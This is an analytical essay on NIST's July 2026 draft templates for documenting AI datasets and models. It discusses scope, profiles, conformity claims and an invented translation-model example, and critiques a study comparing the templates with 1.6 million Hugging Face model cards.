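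Suppose that doctors put 1,000 questions to such a system, and the model alone would give a dangerous answer to 50 of them. The guardrail catches 40 of the 50, but it also blocks 19 of the 950 safe answers. The doctors then see 10 dangerous answers and 59 blocked ones. A document about the model alone would report a failure rate of 5%, which is right for a hospital that downloads the model and runs it without the guardrail. A hospital that buys the whole system would see a rate of 1%, but it would also lose 19 safe answers, which the document would not mention.

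The topic could originally have included system documentation, and NIST's web page still lists the topic as "Documentation about system and data characteristics". By the time of the outline, NIST had narrowed it to datasets and models, despite what it called "substantial interest" in systems. NIST explained that systems raise many further considerations, such as how several models interact, and that system documentation had been studied and practised less thoroughly.

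According to CADE, CDT replied that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, so separate records of a dataset and a model can miss them. CDT also said it had identified several research frameworks for documenting systems. It formally asked NIST only to acknowledge that documenting systems is important and to make clear that future work would focus on it. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, put the point more strongly, saying that documentation must cover the entire system to be effective.

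NIST kept the narrower scope in July 2026 and gave two reasons. Amironesei and Dunietz write that there is a "dearth of literature" on which to base a standard for systems. They add that NIST has found no principled reason to include some components, such as guardrails, and exclude others. If a template covers guardrails, it is hard to justify leaving out the search tool or the interface, and soon the template has to describe the whole system. They invited reviewers to suggest a solution to this problem.

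The claim about literature is difficult to check because the draft's bibliography is empty. There are certainly many examples in practice. *Blueprints of Trust*, by five researchers at the software company Red Hat, lists system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 22 from Meta that explain AI systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as the ones that rank posts. The researchers consider Microsoft's "transparency notes" on its Copilot products equivalent to system cards. They divide the usual contents of a system card into an overview with intended uses, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations. They also propose adding a public record of safety flaws, each numbered as security researchers already number software vulnerabilities.

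The same examples partly support NIST. Meta wrote its cards to help ordinary users understand what they see on its apps, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's focus on a new model's capabilities and safety tests. A document titled "system card" may therefore contain little about how the components fit together. *Blueprints of Trust* itself criticises companies for standardising neither the content nor the format of the cards, and warns that this will confuse buyers.

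Inconsistent practice is a weak reason for leaving systems out, though, because NIST's outline justified standardising model documentation partly by the inconsistency of the many existing templates. NIST could more plausibly argue that researchers know more about how model cards work than how system cards do. Studies of tens of thousands of model cards show which fields developers complete and which they skip. System cards come mostly from a few large companies, so it is harder to learn from them what a small developer could manage.

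NIST's other reason, the lack of a principled line, is better. A template that asked for every component would be long, and many of the components belong to the hospital or its contractors, so the model's developer may know nothing about them. But NIST's default profile for models already includes some information about the system. It has fields for incident reports, performance after release and the ways the developer monitors the model, such as with classifiers, all of which depend on the system in which the model runs. Amironesei and Dunietz also concede that much of their guidance would, with some adaptation, still apply to a wider scope.

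NIST could solve much of the hospital's problem without drawing the line if it asked developers to state which components were running for each test result. The developer in the example would report 50 dangerous answers without the guardrail, and 10 dangerous answers and 19 blocked safe answers with it. This takes a sentence or two and doesn't require describing how the guardrail works. In the July draft, NIST asks for many details about test methods, but not this one.

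The draft lets developers add their own fields, and a profile can add fields for a whole sector. A group of hospitals, for example, could write a profile with fields about guardrails. But the hospitals would have to do that work themselves and then persuade developers to use the profile, and a government template was supposed to solve both problems.

### Who comments and who does not

NIST has made commenting fairly easy. It accepts emailed comments in any form, including bullet points and marked-up copies, and it listed its questions about the outline in order of importance for reviewers with little time. In July 2026 it asked people who used an AI assistant to say so, and to make sure their comments conveyed real experience that an assistant could not easily supply.

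*AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz's slides about the project, lists other ways to give input besides email, including listening sessions, a working group that coordinates AI standards, and NIST's AI consortium. Outside organisations have to arrange the listening sessions, and the other two are established groups, so email is the only channel that a single hospital or a hobbyist who shares models on Hugging Face can count on.

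Even commenting by email takes preparation. Reviewers had five weeks to read a 40-page outline written in the conventions of ISO drafting, where the choice between "should" and "shall" can matter more than a paragraph of explanation. Most of the benefit of a careful comment goes to other people, as it does when someone writes a shared template.

Trade associations get around this problem by pooling the cost. BSA's 43 members share a policy staff, and the Chamber has a technology policy centre. CDT plays a similar role for the public with its AI Governance Lab. Hospitals and schools have associations too, but those also have to deal with funding, staffing and their members' other concerns. People who don't know that an AI system affects them, such as patients whose notes it summarises, are the least likely to have heard of the consultation.

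Groups like these post most of the letters found on organisations' own websites, so lobbyists probably dominate less than those letters suggest. Listening sessions may also have reached people who would never write a letter. NIST could settle the question by reporting how many people commented and what kinds of organisation they came from. The July draft mentions "extensive stakeholder input" without giving either detail, and singles out only industry. Broader participation is one of the Zero Drafts project's two aims, and outsiders cannot judge from the draft whether NIST has achieved it.

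The standard is also easiest to influence while it is still a zero draft. After the handover, anyone who wants to change the text will generally need a place on INCITS/AI or another country's committee, or a member willing to argue for the change.

### After the deadline

The comment period for the July draft closed on September 16, 2026. NIST had said that the next version would "possibly" be final, so it may publish another draft or go straight to INCITS/AI. It gave no date for either, and it is unclear how far the revision has progressed. ANSI noted that NIST may still use late comments in its contributions to the later standards process.

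On November 9, NIST (2026) released another draft, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with comments due by December 18. NIST now calls these systems "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems. In the July documentation draft, NIST plans to take the definitions of "AI system" and "AI model" from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms. If NIST also adopts the new term in that text, somebody will probably have to reverse the change for SC 42.

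## The July 2026 templates for datasets and models

In the July draft, NIST AI 300-1, Amironesei and Dunietz first describe what documentation can change, then advise developers on how to write it, and finally set out the template fields. The advice is only recommended, so conformity depends entirely on the rules given with the fields. The draft covers datasets and AI models of every kind, from chatbots to programs that forecast demand, whether or not their owners release them, but it does not cover whole AI systems.

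### What documentation can change

The first layer lists eleven "outcome dimensions", scales on which results can be better or worse for the developer and others. Amironesei and Dunietz compare each one to a random variable in statistics. Consumer trust, for example, could end up anywhere from very low to very high, and the developer's documentation choices affect how likely each level is.

Four of the dimensions depend on the work of documenting: the resources it uses, collaboration between teams, internal decisions and the speed of release. How easily outsiders can find, judge and build on the model, and how easily attackers can misuse it, depend on the published documentation. Accountability, privacy, trade secrets, legal obligations and trust depend on both.

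An effect comes from the work if it would still occur had the company thrown the document away before release, and from the artifact if it would still occur had an accurate document appeared without anyone doing the work. Some dimensions, such as privacy, require considering both. While compiling facts about a dataset, staff may notice that they can still identify people in it and fix the problem, which protects those people even if the company never publishes the document. The same work could also let an employee identify people without permission.

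The argument about trust is weaker. Amironesei and Dunietz write that outsiders will probably trust a model more if they believe its developers expected to publish documentation, even if the documentation never appears. Staff may well be more careful when they expect outsiders to read about their decisions. But the draft gives no evidence that this expectation increases outsiders' trust, and more trust is only an improvement if the model is trustworthy.

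### How developers should write it

In the second layer, NIST recommends that the artifact be correct, comprehensible, informative, judicious, fresh, interoperable, easy to find and easy to maintain. "Judicious" means leaving out whatever is irrelevant or unsuitable for publication, and "interoperable" means following the same conventions as other developers' documents.

NIST also recommends seven working practices: setting objectives for the documentation, giving staff time and credit for it, keeping the work manageable, writing internal guidelines, starting early, sharing the work among several people and asking readers what they need. A "documentarian" coordinates the work and raises questions, while the specialists who built each part write about it. This suits a large company better than a hobbyist, who has nobody to share the work with.

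Much of the advice depends on what the developer wants. For instance, managers should provide resources "to the extent called for by organizational objectives". NIST asks organisations to consider other people's preferences when they set those objectives, but a company can consider them, choose to publish very little, and still have followed the advice.

Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that a developer who has consulted its readers can gain trust by publishing what the readers said, what the developer did in response and why. NIST's draft would have been better if NIST had done this for the comments on its outline.

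### Four trade-offs

The qualities conflict with each other, and NIST names four common trade-offs. An invented example illustrates them. Halden, a company with 12 employees, has built Halden Translate 2, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) that translates English into Spanish, Portuguese and Haitian Creole. Halden trained it on web pages, parliamentary records, film subtitles and messages from customers of an earlier product.

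**Informativeness can conflict with judiciousness.** Details about the customer messages would help a buyer judge how well the model handles informal language, but they could expose the people who wrote them. NIST says Halden should consider what those customers consented to and respect any earlier agreement with them. It also asks for careful judgement about facts that would help both buyers and attackers.

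**More informative documentation can be harder to read and maintain.** A 60-page report could answer an engineer's questions but overwhelm everyone else. Halden could write separate versions for different readers, but would have to maintain them all. An easier solution is a clear structure that lets people skip sections, or a web page that hides details until the reader asks for them.

**Informativeness against freshness.** Every fact that Halden publishes is another fact to check when it updates the model.

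**Continuous documentation against manageable work.** Notes that Halden makes during training will be more reliable than memories afterwards, but making them interrupts the engineers.

NIST leaves these four choices to developers. Three of them affect how informative the documentation is, and in those cases the developer bears most of the burden of publishing more while outsiders get most of the benefit. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to publish too little. Cards on Hugging Face tend to be short, so excessive length is not the usual problem.

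### The fields

The third layer contains a dataset template with seven top-level fields and a model template with eight. NIST calls these "root fields" and marks each as required, recommended or optional.

| Root field | What it may contain | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, creator and other details that show what the document describes | Required | Required |
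| Intended use | Suitable tasks and sectors, and uses known to be unsuitable | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Licence and other terms for using, changing or sharing it | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | What the data contain, and who collected and processed them | Recommended | No such field |
| Design | Architecture, inputs, outputs and reasons for design choices | No such field | Optional |
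| Training | Training data, objectives and settings | No such field | Optional |
| Evaluation | Test methods, results and analyses of risk | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Who updates it, how they track problems and when they will retire it | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Policies, codes and working practices that the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

In the one required field, the developer must give enough information for a reader to tell whether a particular dataset or model is the one the document describes. A name and version number are normally enough.

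NIST recommends governance information but leaves evaluation information optional, which is odd. Governance information can help a buyer check whether a developer followed relevant laws and policies, but most buyers will first want to know whether the model works. Amironesei and Dunietz don't give a reason for the difference, but support from commenters may explain it. BSA included responsible governance among the goals of transparency, and CDT also wanted more on governance.

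Because information must appear in its proper place, an optional field becomes required when the document includes information that belongs there. Halden may leave out its test results, but if it mentions a score anywhere in the document, it must include an evaluation field that contains the score or points to it. A reader who finds no evaluation field in a conforming document can therefore stop searching it for results, but still doesn't know whether Halden ran any tests.

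The rules also seem to forbid placeholders. If a document includes a field, the field must contain relevant information, so Hugging Face's "More Information Needed" under an evaluation heading would break the rule. But elsewhere NIST says a document can conform to a profile even if a recommended field is "missing or empty". The final text should make clear which rule applies, because an empty heading at least shows readers that information is missing.

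### How profiles work

Anyone can write a profile that adapts the templates to a particular industry, type of model, level of risk or place. A profile may add root fields, divide existing fields into subfields, and set rules for the contents, such as a date format. It may also raise a designation from optional to recommended or required, or from recommended to required, and attach conditions to designations. For example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for photographs of stars would leave it optional. A third might require the policy only where one exists.

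A profile may not lower a designation in the base template. A document that conforms to any profile must also conform to the base template, so a person who knows the eight root fields for models, or a program built to read them, can find information in documents written to an unfamiliar profile. But any requirement in the base template also applies to every profile. If the base template required test results, nobody could write a conforming profile for experimental models that no one has tested yet.

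A profile may also specify when developers must leave information out, so stricter rules do not always produce more disclosure. Such a requirement could protect patients, but a trade association could also write a profile that requires developers to omit the sources of their training data. A model document that followed this profile could still conform to the base template, which makes all information about training optional.

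The ban on loosening also protects only the base template. NIST provides a default profile for datasets and another for models, and invites others to build on them with "additions or modifications". A profile built on a default could therefore be weaker than that default. A claim of conformity must name the base template or a specific profile, so a careful buyer will check which one it names.

#### Subfields and their parents

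When a profile requires a subfield, it must also require the parent field in at least the same cases, because a document cannot include the subfield without its parent. For example, if a profile puts a privacy policy under usage rights and requires that policy whenever a dataset contains personal information, it must also require usage rights for all of those datasets. A similar rule applies to recommendations.

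Requiring a parent field does not make any particular subfield required. The developer must enter something relevant in the parent, but a profile that requires only the evaluation field would accept a description of Halden's test methods without any scores. To be sure of getting scores, the profile must also require the results subfield.

They can also require a subfield only when its parent is present, which leaves the parent optional or recommended. NIST's default model profile has one such rule, which requires developers who report tests of several tasks separately to say which task each set of results concerns. The rule doesn't apply to developers who publish no results.

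### Where the default profiles raise the bar

The default profiles are NIST's suggestion for ordinary use. They divide the root fields into subfields and raise many of the designations.

| Root field | Default dataset profile | Default model profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Recommended if the dataset has a defined task or limitations that users might miss | Recommended |
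| Usage rights and restrictions | Required if outsiders can get the dataset under specific terms, otherwise recommended | The same rule |
| Composition and provenance | Required | No such field |
| Design | No such field | Recommended |
| Training | No such field | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Required if the dataset has a defined task, or if it or similar datasets have caused publicly documented harm | Recommended |
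| Maintenance and monitoring | Recommended in some cases, such as when the maker expects to update the dataset | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The dataset profile has 64 subfields and the model profile has 63, but the dataset profile is stricter. Both always require a short description and an identifier for the version of the document. Under certain conditions, the dataset profile requires another 11 subfields, while the model profile requires only another five. Those five cover version information, a planned retirement date, credit notices, the licence and the label for each task tested.

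The two templates differ most clearly on risk. To conform to the default profile, a dataset's maker must include a risk analysis if harm from that dataset or similar ones has been publicly documented. Under the same condition, a model's developer only *should* include one. The draft does not explain the difference, and it seems backwards, because people usually encounter a dataset's flaws through the models trained on it. The condition is also vague. Almost any translation model is similar to one that has made a harmful mistake, but a developer could define "similar" narrowly enough to avoid the recommendation.

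For model tests, NIST recommends that developers describe their methods, the test data and the results. It recommends known performance limits if users might not notice them. Three useful kinds of evidence remain optional:

- **Outside evaluation.** This field can name the evaluator, the scope of the work and the conditions of access, such as whether the evaluator could examine the model's internals or only send it inputs.
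- **Detailed analyses.** These include the separate results for different groups that Mitchell and colleagues considered essential to a model card in 2018.
- **Reliability.** This covers confidence intervals and whether repeated tests give the same answer.

The longer template in the outline had no field for outside evaluation, but NIST later added one. The field at least gives developers a standard place to report such evaluations, though a developer that publishes only its own results still conforms.

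Several of the conditions depend on what the developer knows. A dataset's maker must describe personal information only if the dataset "is known to contain" it, so a maker who never checks has less to disclose than one who checks carefully. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a maker checked. NIST could fix this by requiring every maker to state whether it did.

Model documents also don't always have to follow the stricter dataset rules in full. The default model profile recommends that developers describe each training and test dataset, and those who do must use the default dataset profile. But they may relax its requirements where information is unavailable or they cannot reveal it. This is sensible for a small developer using somebody else's data, but it also lets a company with secret training data avoid requirements that would apply if it published the data.

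The templates also contain drafting errors. The dataset profile recommends a subfield on annotation, the labels people add to data, but makes its parent field optional, which breaks NIST's own rule. The model profile lists version information as required in some cases and refers readers to two subfields for the conditions, but one is unrelated to versions and the other does not exist. The subfields NIST probably meant, for the version identifier and release date, are only recommended. Such mistakes are normal in a first draft, but a developer who wants to claim conformity has to know which reading is right.

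### A translation model documented three ways

Suppose Halden knows the following about Halden Translate 2. The model has 3 billion parameters, and its licence allows commercial use if users credit the company. Haitian Creole made up less than 1% of the training data. Professional translators judged 91% of the model's translations of news sentences acceptable. In another test, the model changed a number in 30 of 2,000 sentences containing numbers (1.5%). Several clinics have asked whether they can use the model for discharge instructions, which tell patients how to care for themselves at home. Nobody outside Halden has tested the model.

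#### The minimum for the base template

Halden can conform by writing only "Halden Translate 2, version 2.1" under the heading "Identifying descriptors". It should also say something about governance but doesn't have to.

A clinic that reads this document learns which model it concerns, but not the model's languages, licence or test results. If Halden adds a sentence about the licence, that sentence must go under usage rights, which gives the document a second field. The template has then organised what Halden chose to publish without affecting that choice.

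#### The default model profile

To conform to the default model profile, Halden must add a short description, a version number for the document, the licence, and the credit notice required by the licence. It would also have to give a retirement date if it had planned one. The rule on version information is unclear, but Halden has already given the version.

The clinic now knows how large the model is, that it translates text from English into three languages, and that the clinic may use the model if it credits Halden. Polish isn't one of the three languages, so anyone who needs it can rule the model out. The clinic still has no information about how well the model translates, yet Halden can truthfully claim conformity to NIST's default profile.

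If Halden also follows the recommendations, the document becomes much more useful. It gives the intended task, the training datasets, the test methods and the score of 91%. The number errors belong under performance limits because users could easily miss them. Halden knows that clinics are likely to try the model, so if it considers the model technically unsuited to medical text, it should say so. It should also explain how it monitors the model and how it checked the document for accuracy.

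The clinic can now see a serious reason for caution, since a changed number in a discharge instruction could be a dose. But it still can't tell how the model performs in each language, because detailed analyses are optional. The share of Haitian Creole in the training data might have been a warning, but neither default profile has a separate subfield for language. Halden could report the share under data characteristics if it thought to.

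Both versions of the document conform to the same profile, so a buyer who sees only the claim of conformity cannot tell whether Halden has disclosed the number errors.

#### An invented medical profile

Suppose a hospital association writes a stricter profile for translation models. It requires a risk analysis, a list of unsuitable uses and an evaluation by an organisation independent of the developer. It also adds a required subfield for clinical errors. For each language, two medical translators must check 1,000 sentences from real discharge instructions and count those with an error that could change a patient's treatment. This subfield belongs under test results, which belong under evaluation, so the association must also require both of those fields.

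Halden pays for the tests and publishes the results. The last column below shows the chance that a sheet of 25 sentences contains at least one serious error. If each sentence has the same error rate *p* and errors are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵.

| Language | Sentences with a serious error, out of 1,000 | Chance of at least one in a 25-sentence sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6 | 14% |
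| Portuguese | 9 | 20% |
| Haitian Creole | 41 | 65% |

The average error rate of 1.9% hides the higher rate for Haitian Creole, whose 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 5%. Even at 3%, about half of the sheets would contain a serious error, or perhaps fewer, since errors probably cluster in difficult sheets. A clinic can now see that a person should check both the Haitian Creole and the Spanish translations before patients receive them.

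Getting this knowledge takes a lot of time and money. Two translators who each check all 3,000 sentences, at 60 an hour, need 100 hours between them, and the outside evaluation costs extra. A hospital association can reasonably ask for that from a company that wants to sell to hospitals, but NIST could hardly ask for it from everyone who shares a translation model.

### Whether the base template should require more

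The cost of such tests is one argument for light requirements. Another is that a student's experiment, a bank's fraud detector and a leading chatbot need different evidence, yet any "shall" in the base template would apply to all three. Amironesei and Dunietz say they designed the base templates "to maximize flexibility" and could be more prescriptive in the default profiles because organisations can always choose another profile.

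Light requirements may also help the template spread. According to ANSI, NIST hopes to give a starting point to organisations that cannot afford to develop their own templates. A small developer can begin by filling in a name and a licence, then add more later. Even a sparse document is easier for software to search if it uses the same headings as everyone else's. Compulsory fields can also produce filler. Requiring everyone to write about limitations might produce many more of the disclaimers already common on Hugging Face.

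The main objection is that buyers learn so little from a claim of conformity. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST introduction (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), points out that a coffee pot can meet a standard for its cord and still be electrically unsafe, because the standard ignores the heating element. It advises choosing standards that cover every characteristic essential to the purpose. If the purpose is to help outsiders judge whether a model suits them, a template that can omit intended use, licence and test results does not cover everything essential.

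Buyers may not realise that conformity concerns only the document. Halden could report that its model mistranslates half of all sentences and still conform. But "conforms to the NIST template" sounds like a judgement on quality, especially to a clinic that has never read the draft. Developers have some reason to advertise conformity, since the claim takes only one line of text. If many do so, buyers will no longer be able to use it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

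The evidence that businesses needed such a light template is mixed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for less prescriptive language, but it also praised the outline's model template, in which NIST recommended all eight fields, for striking "the right balance". The Chamber was praising the format, so it might still have opposed making the fields compulsory. But its letter does not show that businesses would have rejected a template that at least recommended evaluation.

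NIST could keep most of the flexibility by requiring every root field to be present and letting developers answer "not tested" or "withheld". For Halden this would take a few minutes. The clinic would see that evidence was missing and would know whether to ask for a test or for the results of an existing one. The default dataset profile similarly allows a maker to state that there was no annotation.

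Some developers would use "withheld" for everything, lawyers might worry about publicly admitting that the company had not tested its product, and there would be more boilerplate. But a short, standard answer is less misleading than a vague disclaimer, and software could count it. This seems a better compromise than one required field, particularly because profiles could still call for more. It would also fit CDT's view, as CADE summarises it, that documentation should be meaningful and not merely procedural.

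### How a buyer could demand more

A conformity assessment scheme can make NIST's recommendations compulsory without changing the template. Carnahan and Phelps describe conformity assessment as showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. A scheme is the set of activities that assessors repeat for a particular group of products. They gather evidence, for example by testing, inspection or audit. Somebody then reviews the evidence and, if it is sufficient, issues an attestation, a formal statement that the product meets the requirements. The supplier can make this statement itself, or an independent body can certify the product.

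In a footnote to the July draft, Amironesei and Dunietz confirm that a scheme may require fields that a profile only recommends. For the default model profile, this would add 11 required subfields in every case and up to 17 more where their conditions apply. To pass, Halden would have to publish its test results and the number errors. Outside evaluation would remain optional, so a buyer who wanted it would need to ask for it separately or use a stricter profile.

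NIST does not set up a scheme in the draft. A federal agency could create one for the models it buys, and hospitals or a company that hosts models could do the same. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, advise agencies to consult the people affected and to reuse existing public and private programmes where they can. Without reuse, a small developer could face five schemes with different compulsory fields and again have to write five documents. A shared profile would reduce that risk.

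A program could confirm in seconds that Halden has filled in every required field, but somebody would have to examine the records or repeat the test to confirm that translators accepted 91% of its sentences. Carnahan and Phelps stress that the value of an assessment depends on the assessor's competence and impartiality, and on which activities the scheme includes.

### Whether the entries are true

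The draft does little to check whether entries are true. NIST recommends, but does not require, that documents contain "factual, technically precise, evidence-based information", and it warns that errors can create legal and reputational risks. An entry must match the description of its field, but the draft does not explicitly require it to be accurate. One could argue that an invented score is not "evidence" of quality and so doesn't belong in the evaluation field. NIST would do better to make accuracy an explicit requirement. This would not burden honest developers, and it would make a claim of conformity invalid if the document contained a false score.

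After the outline, NIST added a subfield on quality control of the document, which both default profiles recommend. In it, the developer describes how it ensured the document's accuracy and may record who reviewed it and when. This could catch honest mistakes, such as a score left over from an earlier version. It is less useful against exaggeration, because the reviewer can work for the company selling the model.

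The default profiles also have an optional field for a cryptographic signature. The developer signs the model file, or a list of digital fingerprints of the data, and anyone can then check that a downloaded copy matches what the developer signed. A clinic can use the signature to detect whether somebody altered the file on the way, but can't use it to check whether the model translates as well as Halden claims.

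Outsiders can best check the reported results by repeating the tests. Amironesei and Dunietz mention that documentation can make reproducibility easier, and the recommended fields for test methods and data would help. Because Halden Translate 2 is an open-weight model, a university could download it and run the same 2,000 sentences if Halden published them. Repeating a test is harder when outsiders can reach a model only through its developer's online service, because the developer can change the model between its own test and theirs. For such a model, the optional field on outside evaluation may contain the only evidence in the document that does not rely on the developer's word.

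## Comparing NIST's template with 1.6 million model cards

For its September 2025 outline, NIST looked for fields with clear support from research and from the people it had consulted. This support is good evidence that many people want the fields, but weaker evidence that the templates resemble what developers already write or that anyone can use the finished documents to choose a model.

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, NIST researchers Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) compared the outline's templates with the model cards on Hugging Face. They worry that standards fall behind a field that changes so quickly, so they want software to compare NIST's templates with new cards regularly and suggest updates. They also hope to give developers an automatic score for their documentation. The paper came out in April 2026, before NIST rewrote the fields for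 its July draft. The paper's conclusions do not necessarily reflect NIST's views.

On December 22, 2025, Hugging Face hosted 2,305,649 models. Of these, 753,881 (33%) had no card, down from 57% in 2022. Bajcsy and Keyrouz downloaded 1,576,166 README files, which took nearly 18 days. They discarded 14 files, totaling 56.5 gigabytes, in which developers had mistakenly put the model's parameters. The remaining files totaled 4.9 gigabytes.

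Apart from its comparison with NIST's template, the paper reports that about 1.5 million models, roughly two-thirds of the total, had no label for the task they perform. A hospital that filtered the site for models that summarise text would miss any that lacked the label.

### The heading test

Bajcsy and Keyrouz first compared headings. They attached each heading to the ones above it, so "Metric" under "Evaluation" became "Evaluation Metric". They then compared every heading in a card with every heading in NIST's template, using this score:

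score = 100 × (length of the words that both headings contain) ÷ (length of the card's heading)

Two headings matched if they scored at least 25, and a card matched the template if it had at least one matching heading. Bajcsy and Keyrouz call this "the lowest bar for compliance".

They tried a second score based on edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one heading into another, and required a score of 50 for a match. As printed, the formula gives identical headings a zero, but in the paper's examples higher scores mean greater similarity.

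The researchers ran both tests on three small samples, which contain fewer than 150 cards in total.

| Sample | Cards | Dataset template, shared words | Model template, shared words | Dataset template, edit distance | Model template, edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000th model, in order of downloads | 16 | 31% | 44% | 31% | 31% |
| Models with over 10 million downloads or over 4,000 likes | 39 | 56% | 54% | 36% | 44% |
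| Models from five ranges of downloads, up to 100,000 | 92 | 35% | 35% | 21% | 29% |

The cards of popular models matched more often than those in the third sample, which Bajcsy and Keyrouz treat as typical. With so few cards, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The gap for the model template is 19 percentage points when matches are based on shared words, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 38. The gaps based on edit distance are smaller, and their intervals include zero.

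The third sample is also better documented than the site as a whole. The researchers drew 20 models from each of the five download ranges, so a fifth of the sample had at least 10,000 downloads, though few models on the site have that many. Only 8 of the 100 models lacked a card, compared with a third of all models on the site. The match rate for a card picked at random could well be lower than 35%.

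Bajcsy and Keyrouz conclude that a typical card "can be improved by around 20%" on the first score or 15% on the second. But these numbers are differences between the shares of cards that pass a test, so they don't measure how far any single card falls short. A card that already has one matching heading can't improve on this test.

#### What counts as a match

The paper examines one card in detail, for a language model with ten downloads. The card is still titled "Model Card for Model ID", the default that its developer was supposed to replace. Five of its headings match NIST's dataset template. One, "Model Details", matches a template heading about contact details and a web address because both contain the word "Details". If each word counts once, "Details" makes up 7 of the 25 characters in the card's full heading, or 28%, close to the published score of 29.

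Edit distance pairs the card's heading for test data with the template's heading for identifying descriptors, even though the first concerns how the developer tested the model and the second concerns the name of a dataset. The pair scores 51 because enough of the letters in the two headings match.

Neither test covers the text under a heading, so the card would still match if the developer had left all five sections blank. A card that described the same subjects carefully in plain paragraphs, without headings, would fail.

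Model cards should resemble NIST's model template more than its dataset template. But on shared words, the popular cards matched the dataset template slightly more often, and the third sample matched both equally. The shared-word test is probably matching general words such as "evaluation" and "use", which appear in both templates. Edit distance favours the model template in the two larger samples, but the false match on test data suggests that its matches need checking by hand.

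Grading what developers wrote would be more informative. Mamirov and colleagues did this for their 100 cards, using three levels from "detailed" to "absent". Grading takes much longer, but the heading test covered a similar number of cards.

### The word comparison

The other comparison used all 1,576,152 remaining cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz removed very common words, such as "the", and counted how often each remaining word appeared. The cards contained 841,220 distinct words and NIST's templates contained 305; 277 words appeared in both.

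They summarised the overlap with cosine similarity. This treats the word counts of each text as coordinates, so that each text becomes an arrow, and measures the angle between the two arrows. If *a* and *b* are the counts of a word in the two texts, the formula is:

cosine = Σ(*a* × *b*) ÷ (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

If one text contains "model" twice and "data" once, and another contains "model" once and "data" twice, their cosine is (2 + 2) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0.

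The words in the templates and cards had a cosine similarity of 0.447, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Bajcsy and Keyrouz describe the angle as about 45 degrees, but that would be a cosine of 0.707. The two sets of words are therefore less alike than the paper suggests.

They also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much information is lost when the word frequencies of one text stand in for those of another. It was 15.2 in one direction and 5.8 in the other, which they interpret as about three times as much loss when the templates stand in for the cards. In that direction, the formula divides by each word's frequency in the templates, which is zero for 840,943 of the cards' words. The software must have skipped these words or replaced the zeros with a small number. The result depends heavily on that choice, which the paper doesn't explain.

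#### Words that no card contains

Bajcsy and Keyrouz list 28 words that appear in the templates but supposedly in none of the cards, including "available", "number", "base", "responsible" and "benchmarks". It is very unlikely that none of the 1.6 million model cards used the word "available". A Hugging Face card for Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the popular models in the study's sample, mentions "publicly available online data" and "common industry benchmarks".

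Of the 28 words on the list, 25 contain the letter "b", and the other three are "which", "addendums" and "rightsholders". None of the 20 most frequent words in the cards or the 20 most prominent shared words contains a "b". The most likely explanation is that the software lost or altered words with a "b" when it read the cards. "Which" is probably on the list because the researchers removed it from the cards as a common word but left it in the templates.

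Bajcsy and Keyrouz say the missing words need further investigation, but they also suggest, for instance, that "reliability" is missing because it is an open research problem. That explanation is unnecessary if the word was lost in processing. Such a fault could also affect the later results, which depend on counting the words that cards share with the templates.

#### Words that may come from blank forms

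The four most frequent words in the cards were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional". An unfilled copy of the default card on Hugging Face contains the phrase "more information needed" 39 times and the label "optional" 14 times. The researchers removed common words, which may be why "more" is not among the top four. Much of what the study counts as community practice may therefore be text that developers never replaced.

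This is an inference, because the study doesn't count unfilled cards. But a modest number of them would be enough. In a preview of 40 cards from a user's collection on Hugging Face, four still had the default title. If one card in ten were an untouched default, these cards alone would account for an average of almost four uses of "needed" per card across the site. The preview is far too small to establish the real share.

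Bajcsy and Keyrouz say the cards emphasise "optional", "log" and "NaN" more than NIST does. Software prints "NaN" ("not a number") when a calculation has no valid result. "Log" and "NaN" seem more likely to come from tables that training software automatically writes into cards than to reflect what developers consider important about a model.

The templates' vocabulary has a similar problem. "Provide", "describe" and "identify" are among its most frequent words because NIST wrote the templates as instructions, and a developer can follow the instruction "describe the license" without using the word "describe".

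As a result, a high word score may be a bad sign. The default card contains "information", "needed", "evaluation", "training" and "limitations", which are also in NIST's templates. If Halden, the invented translation company, reported how often its model changes numbers, its score would rise very little, although that is the fact a clinic most needs.

### Whether good cards lead to downloads

Bajcsy and Keyrouz also asked whether models with template-like cards get more downloads. They ranked the models in each sample by how many words their cards shared with the templates, ranked them again by downloads, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The confidence intervals below are approximations based on the sample sizes.

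| Sample | Models | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000th model | 16 | 0.31 | −0.22 to 0.70 |
| Most downloaded models | 21 | −0.04 | −0.46 to 0.40 |
| Models from five ranges of downloads | 92 | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.50 |

The middle sample contains only the 21 models with more than 10 million downloads, and not the full 39 from the heading test.

Only the largest sample gives reasonable evidence of any relationship, and the relationship is weak. When the researchers used the numbers of shared words and downloads instead of their ranks, the correlation in that sample fell to 0.15, which is compatible with zero.

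The sample of 16 is even less informative than its size suggests. One model had 148,550,580 downloads, the next had 102, and the rest had between 30 and none. Most of the ranking therefore depends on differences such as eight downloads versus seven. The researchers also looked at diagrams of the headings in these 16 cards and judged by eye that complex structures were not associated with more downloads.

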